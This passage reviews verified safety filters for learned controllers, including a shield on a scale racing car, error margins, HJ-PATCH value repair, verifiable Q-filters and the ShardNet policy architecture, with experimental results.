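In the racing task, a one-tenth-scale car must pass obstacles. Its state consists of the sideways distance e from the planned path, the heading error ψ, and the free room to the left and right. For each metre travelled, e changes by ψ and ψ changes by the steering command u, which lies between −0.31 and 0.31. The car must stay within the free room and keep ψ between −0.40 and 0.40 radians.

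This resembles the braking car, with heading in place of speed. At ψ = 0.40, the car needs about 1.3 metres to straighten out and drifts about 0.26 metres sideways while doing so. If it has less room than this on the side it drifts towards, no control action can keep it safe.

The proved set is for a backup policy that steers towards the middle of the corridor and takes over from the ordinary controller whenever a shield intervenes. Clement and colleagues tested the shield in a physics simulator with randomly placed obstacles, sensor errors and a steering delay.

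| Controller | Runs with a collision | Average share of steps with an override | Average smallest distance to an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controller alone | 5 of 5 | 0% | −0.07 m |
| Backup alone | 4 of 5 | 100% | −0.04 m |
| Ordinary controller with shield | 0 of 5 | 58% | 0.68 m |

The backup policy collided four times, even though it is the policy the proof covers. From any state in the proved set, it should never hit anything, so either those runs began outside the set or the simulated car did not behave like the model.

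One likely reason is that the model keeps the corridor's widths constant, so the proof covers each corridor only while its widths stay the same. Suppose the car has 0.5 metres of room on the left and is heading left at ψ = 0.40, so it can straighten out in time. If an obstacle then reduces the room to 0.2 metres, a crash immediately becomes unavoidable, even though every earlier step met the successor condition.

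The model also measures progress in metres and leaves out time and speed, so it cannot represent a steering delay. In the simulation, steering commands took effect after 0.11 seconds, so the shield predicted the car's state at that point and checked it instead of the current state. If the predicted state was outside the set, the car braked. The proof does not cover this braking, and a car that met the proof's assumptions would never need it. The shielded runs therefore tested the learned set, the path planner, the delay correction and the brakes together.

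Five runs are enough to show that this combination helped. If the shield made no difference, the chance of all five collisions happening in the unshielded runs would be 1 in 252. But five runs can't show that collisions are rare, because a controller that collides in 45% of runs still has a 5% chance of completing five without a collision. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs end in a collision would take 299 runs without one.

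Clement and colleagues also drove a physical car on a track it had not encountered before, once without obstacles and once past six, and it did not collide in either run. This shows that the shield can run on a real vehicle, but two runs are little evidence of how often it would fail.

### What a margin for model error would need

The safety theorem for the shield assumes that the model of the car under the backup policy is exact at every state in the set. Clement and colleagues suggest relaxing this with a margin. Suppose the real next state is never further than e from the model's prediction, and V̂ changes by at most L per unit of distance. It is then enough to prove that

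V̂(x) ≤ 0 implies V̂(f̂_π(x)) ≤ −Le,

where f̂_π is the model. The real next state has a value at most Le higher than the predicted one, so its value is at most 0 and it is in the set.

Such a proof needs a value for e that holds at every state in the set, including states that the car rarely visits. Test drives provide only samples, so on a real vehicle e would have to come from physical limits or a statistical estimate, and an estimate would make the whole guarantee statistical. L is easier to get because it depends only on the network. But the simplest bound, which multiplies the sizes of the layers' weights, is usually much too high and would make the margin larger than necessary.

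The value must also fall by at least Le in one step at the edge of the set. Retraining would have to create this slack, probably by shrinking the set. The barrier function for the braking car, B = 0.6v(v + 1) − d, falls by at least 0.2 per step while the car is moving. B would therefore still not rise if the car ended each such step up to 0.2 units closer to the wall than predicted.

Clement and colleagues note that errors in the network model affect only the backup, because the shield checks the ordinary controller's actions using the known dynamics. On a physical car, however, the "known" dynamics are also an approximation, so both checks need a margin. A fitted constraint function also needs a margin, because without one the exclusion proof covers only the fitted version of h.

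A margin could also cover a corridor that narrows gradually, but not an obstacle that appears right in front of the car. If that could happen, no set of states in which the car is moving would be an invariant, so the model would have to include a minimum distance at which the sensors detect obstacles.

### Repairing values on a grid

*Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Tonkens, Toofanian and colleagues, 2023) corrects a learned function without retraining it. In this paper, the function assigns high values to safe states. The method, HJ-PATCH, copies these values onto a grid and recomputes only those near the edge of the set, where the system can leave it.

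At each grid point near the edge, the algorithm checks whether any available action can stop the value from falling. If none can, it lowers the value at that point. It then rechecks the changed points and their neighbours, as long as they are near the edge, and stops when nothing changes. Tonkens and colleagues prove that the result is the largest control invariant set inside the original one. The algorithm never raises a value, so it cannot add safe states that the network left out.

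The theorem applies only at the grid points. Between them, the method relies on a fine enough grid or on another margin, proportional to the grid spacing. In tests with four and six variables, the grids were too coarse for a guarantee. The table gives the share of runs that became unsafe when each function filtered a simple linear controller. Every run started inside the set of the function used as the filter.

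| Quadrotor model | Learned function | HJ-PATCH | Whole grid recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 variables | 52.7% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| 6 variables | 57.3% | 0.7% | 16.2% |

HJ-PATCH needed about a thirteenth as many updates as the full computation with four variables, and about a hundredth as many with six. Tonkens and colleagues estimate that this lets grid methods handle one or two more dimensions. The repair greatly improves the learned function in practice, but the remaining failures show that the repaired sets are not invariants of the filtered system.

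### Filters that score actions

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, verify a filter that scores actions with a network Q(x, a), as the cart-pole filter did. It permits an action if the score is at most 0. They prove two conditions:

- If Q(x, a) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0.
- If Q(x, a) ≤ 0, then some action a′ satisfies Q(f(x, a), a′) ≤ 0.

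Actions are permitted only in safe states, and every permitted action leads to a state that also has a permitted action. Li and colleagues call the filter model-free because it needs no model while it runs, but the proof of the second condition uses f.

That proof is harder because the condition includes "some action", so the solver would have to search over a′ for every pair (x, a). Li and colleagues instead train a second network to output a good a′ and check only that action. If it is permitted, the condition holds, so the check is sound. It can still raise false alarms, because a different action may be permitted when the network's choice is not.

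With an ordinary network, the set was empty on all four test systems after retraining and verification. Li and colleagues then changed the architecture. One part of the new network processes the state alone, another processes the state and action together, and the final score is the inner product of their outputs. This suits the problem because, over a short time step, the effect of an action on the value is roughly the action multiplied by a factor that depends on the state. The new network kept a substantial verified set on all four systems, but the solver must then handle products of variables, which are harder than linear constraints.

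Chung and Kousik (2026), in *ShardNet*, trace much of the shrinkage to false alarms instead. When the suggested a′ is poor, Li and colleagues' method penalises Q even though Q may be correct. Chung and Kousik check each reported counterexample exactly, by finding the best a′ for that one pair. If the alarm is false, they retrain the network that suggests actions and leave Q alone. (They also blame the bounds used in the earlier batched search, but as Li and colleagues describe them, those bounds can only miss violations, not invent them.)

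On the double integrator, this gave a verified set three times as large, after 113 retraining iterations instead of 444, with an ordinary ReLU network. In this rerun, even Li and colleagues' procedure produced a non-empty set with such a network, possibly because the training settings differed. So an ordinary network can work, at least with two state variables.

### Building the successor condition into the policy

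ShardNet is a policy architecture that restricts its output to actions that keep the system inside a given proved set. For the current state, these permitted actions form a collection of convex pieces, because a ReLU network is linear on each of its regions. A base network proposes an action. If that action is not permitted, a second network predicts which piece is closest, and ShardNet solves a small optimisation problem to find the nearest action in that piece.

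The policy meets the successor condition whatever the networks' weights are. If the second network's output is inaccurate, the action may be further from the proposal than necessary, but it is still permitted. The correction step can also be included in training, so the base network learns with the restriction in place, whereas a shield is usually added to a policy that has already been trained.

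In one test, the policy had to imitate a given controller while staying inside a non-convex set. With ordinary training, the policy matched the controller almost perfectly but violated the successor condition. An earlier method restored safety by repairing the policy after training, with an imitation error of 0.8. ShardNet's error was 0.3, and it was safe from the start of training.

All this assumes that a permitted action exists in every state of the set, so the hard part of the proof concerns the set rather than the policy. Chung and Kousik tested this assumption on the double integrator with 3,000 runs of 10 steps for each Q-network. No run left the set with either of the two verified networks. With an unverified network, 0.667% of the runs became unsafe, and in 0.167% the policy reached a state with no permitted action. Even for this two-variable system, the permitted states and actions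 formed between 5,325 and 13,251 pieces, and Chung and Kousik have not yet applied the method to a larger system.
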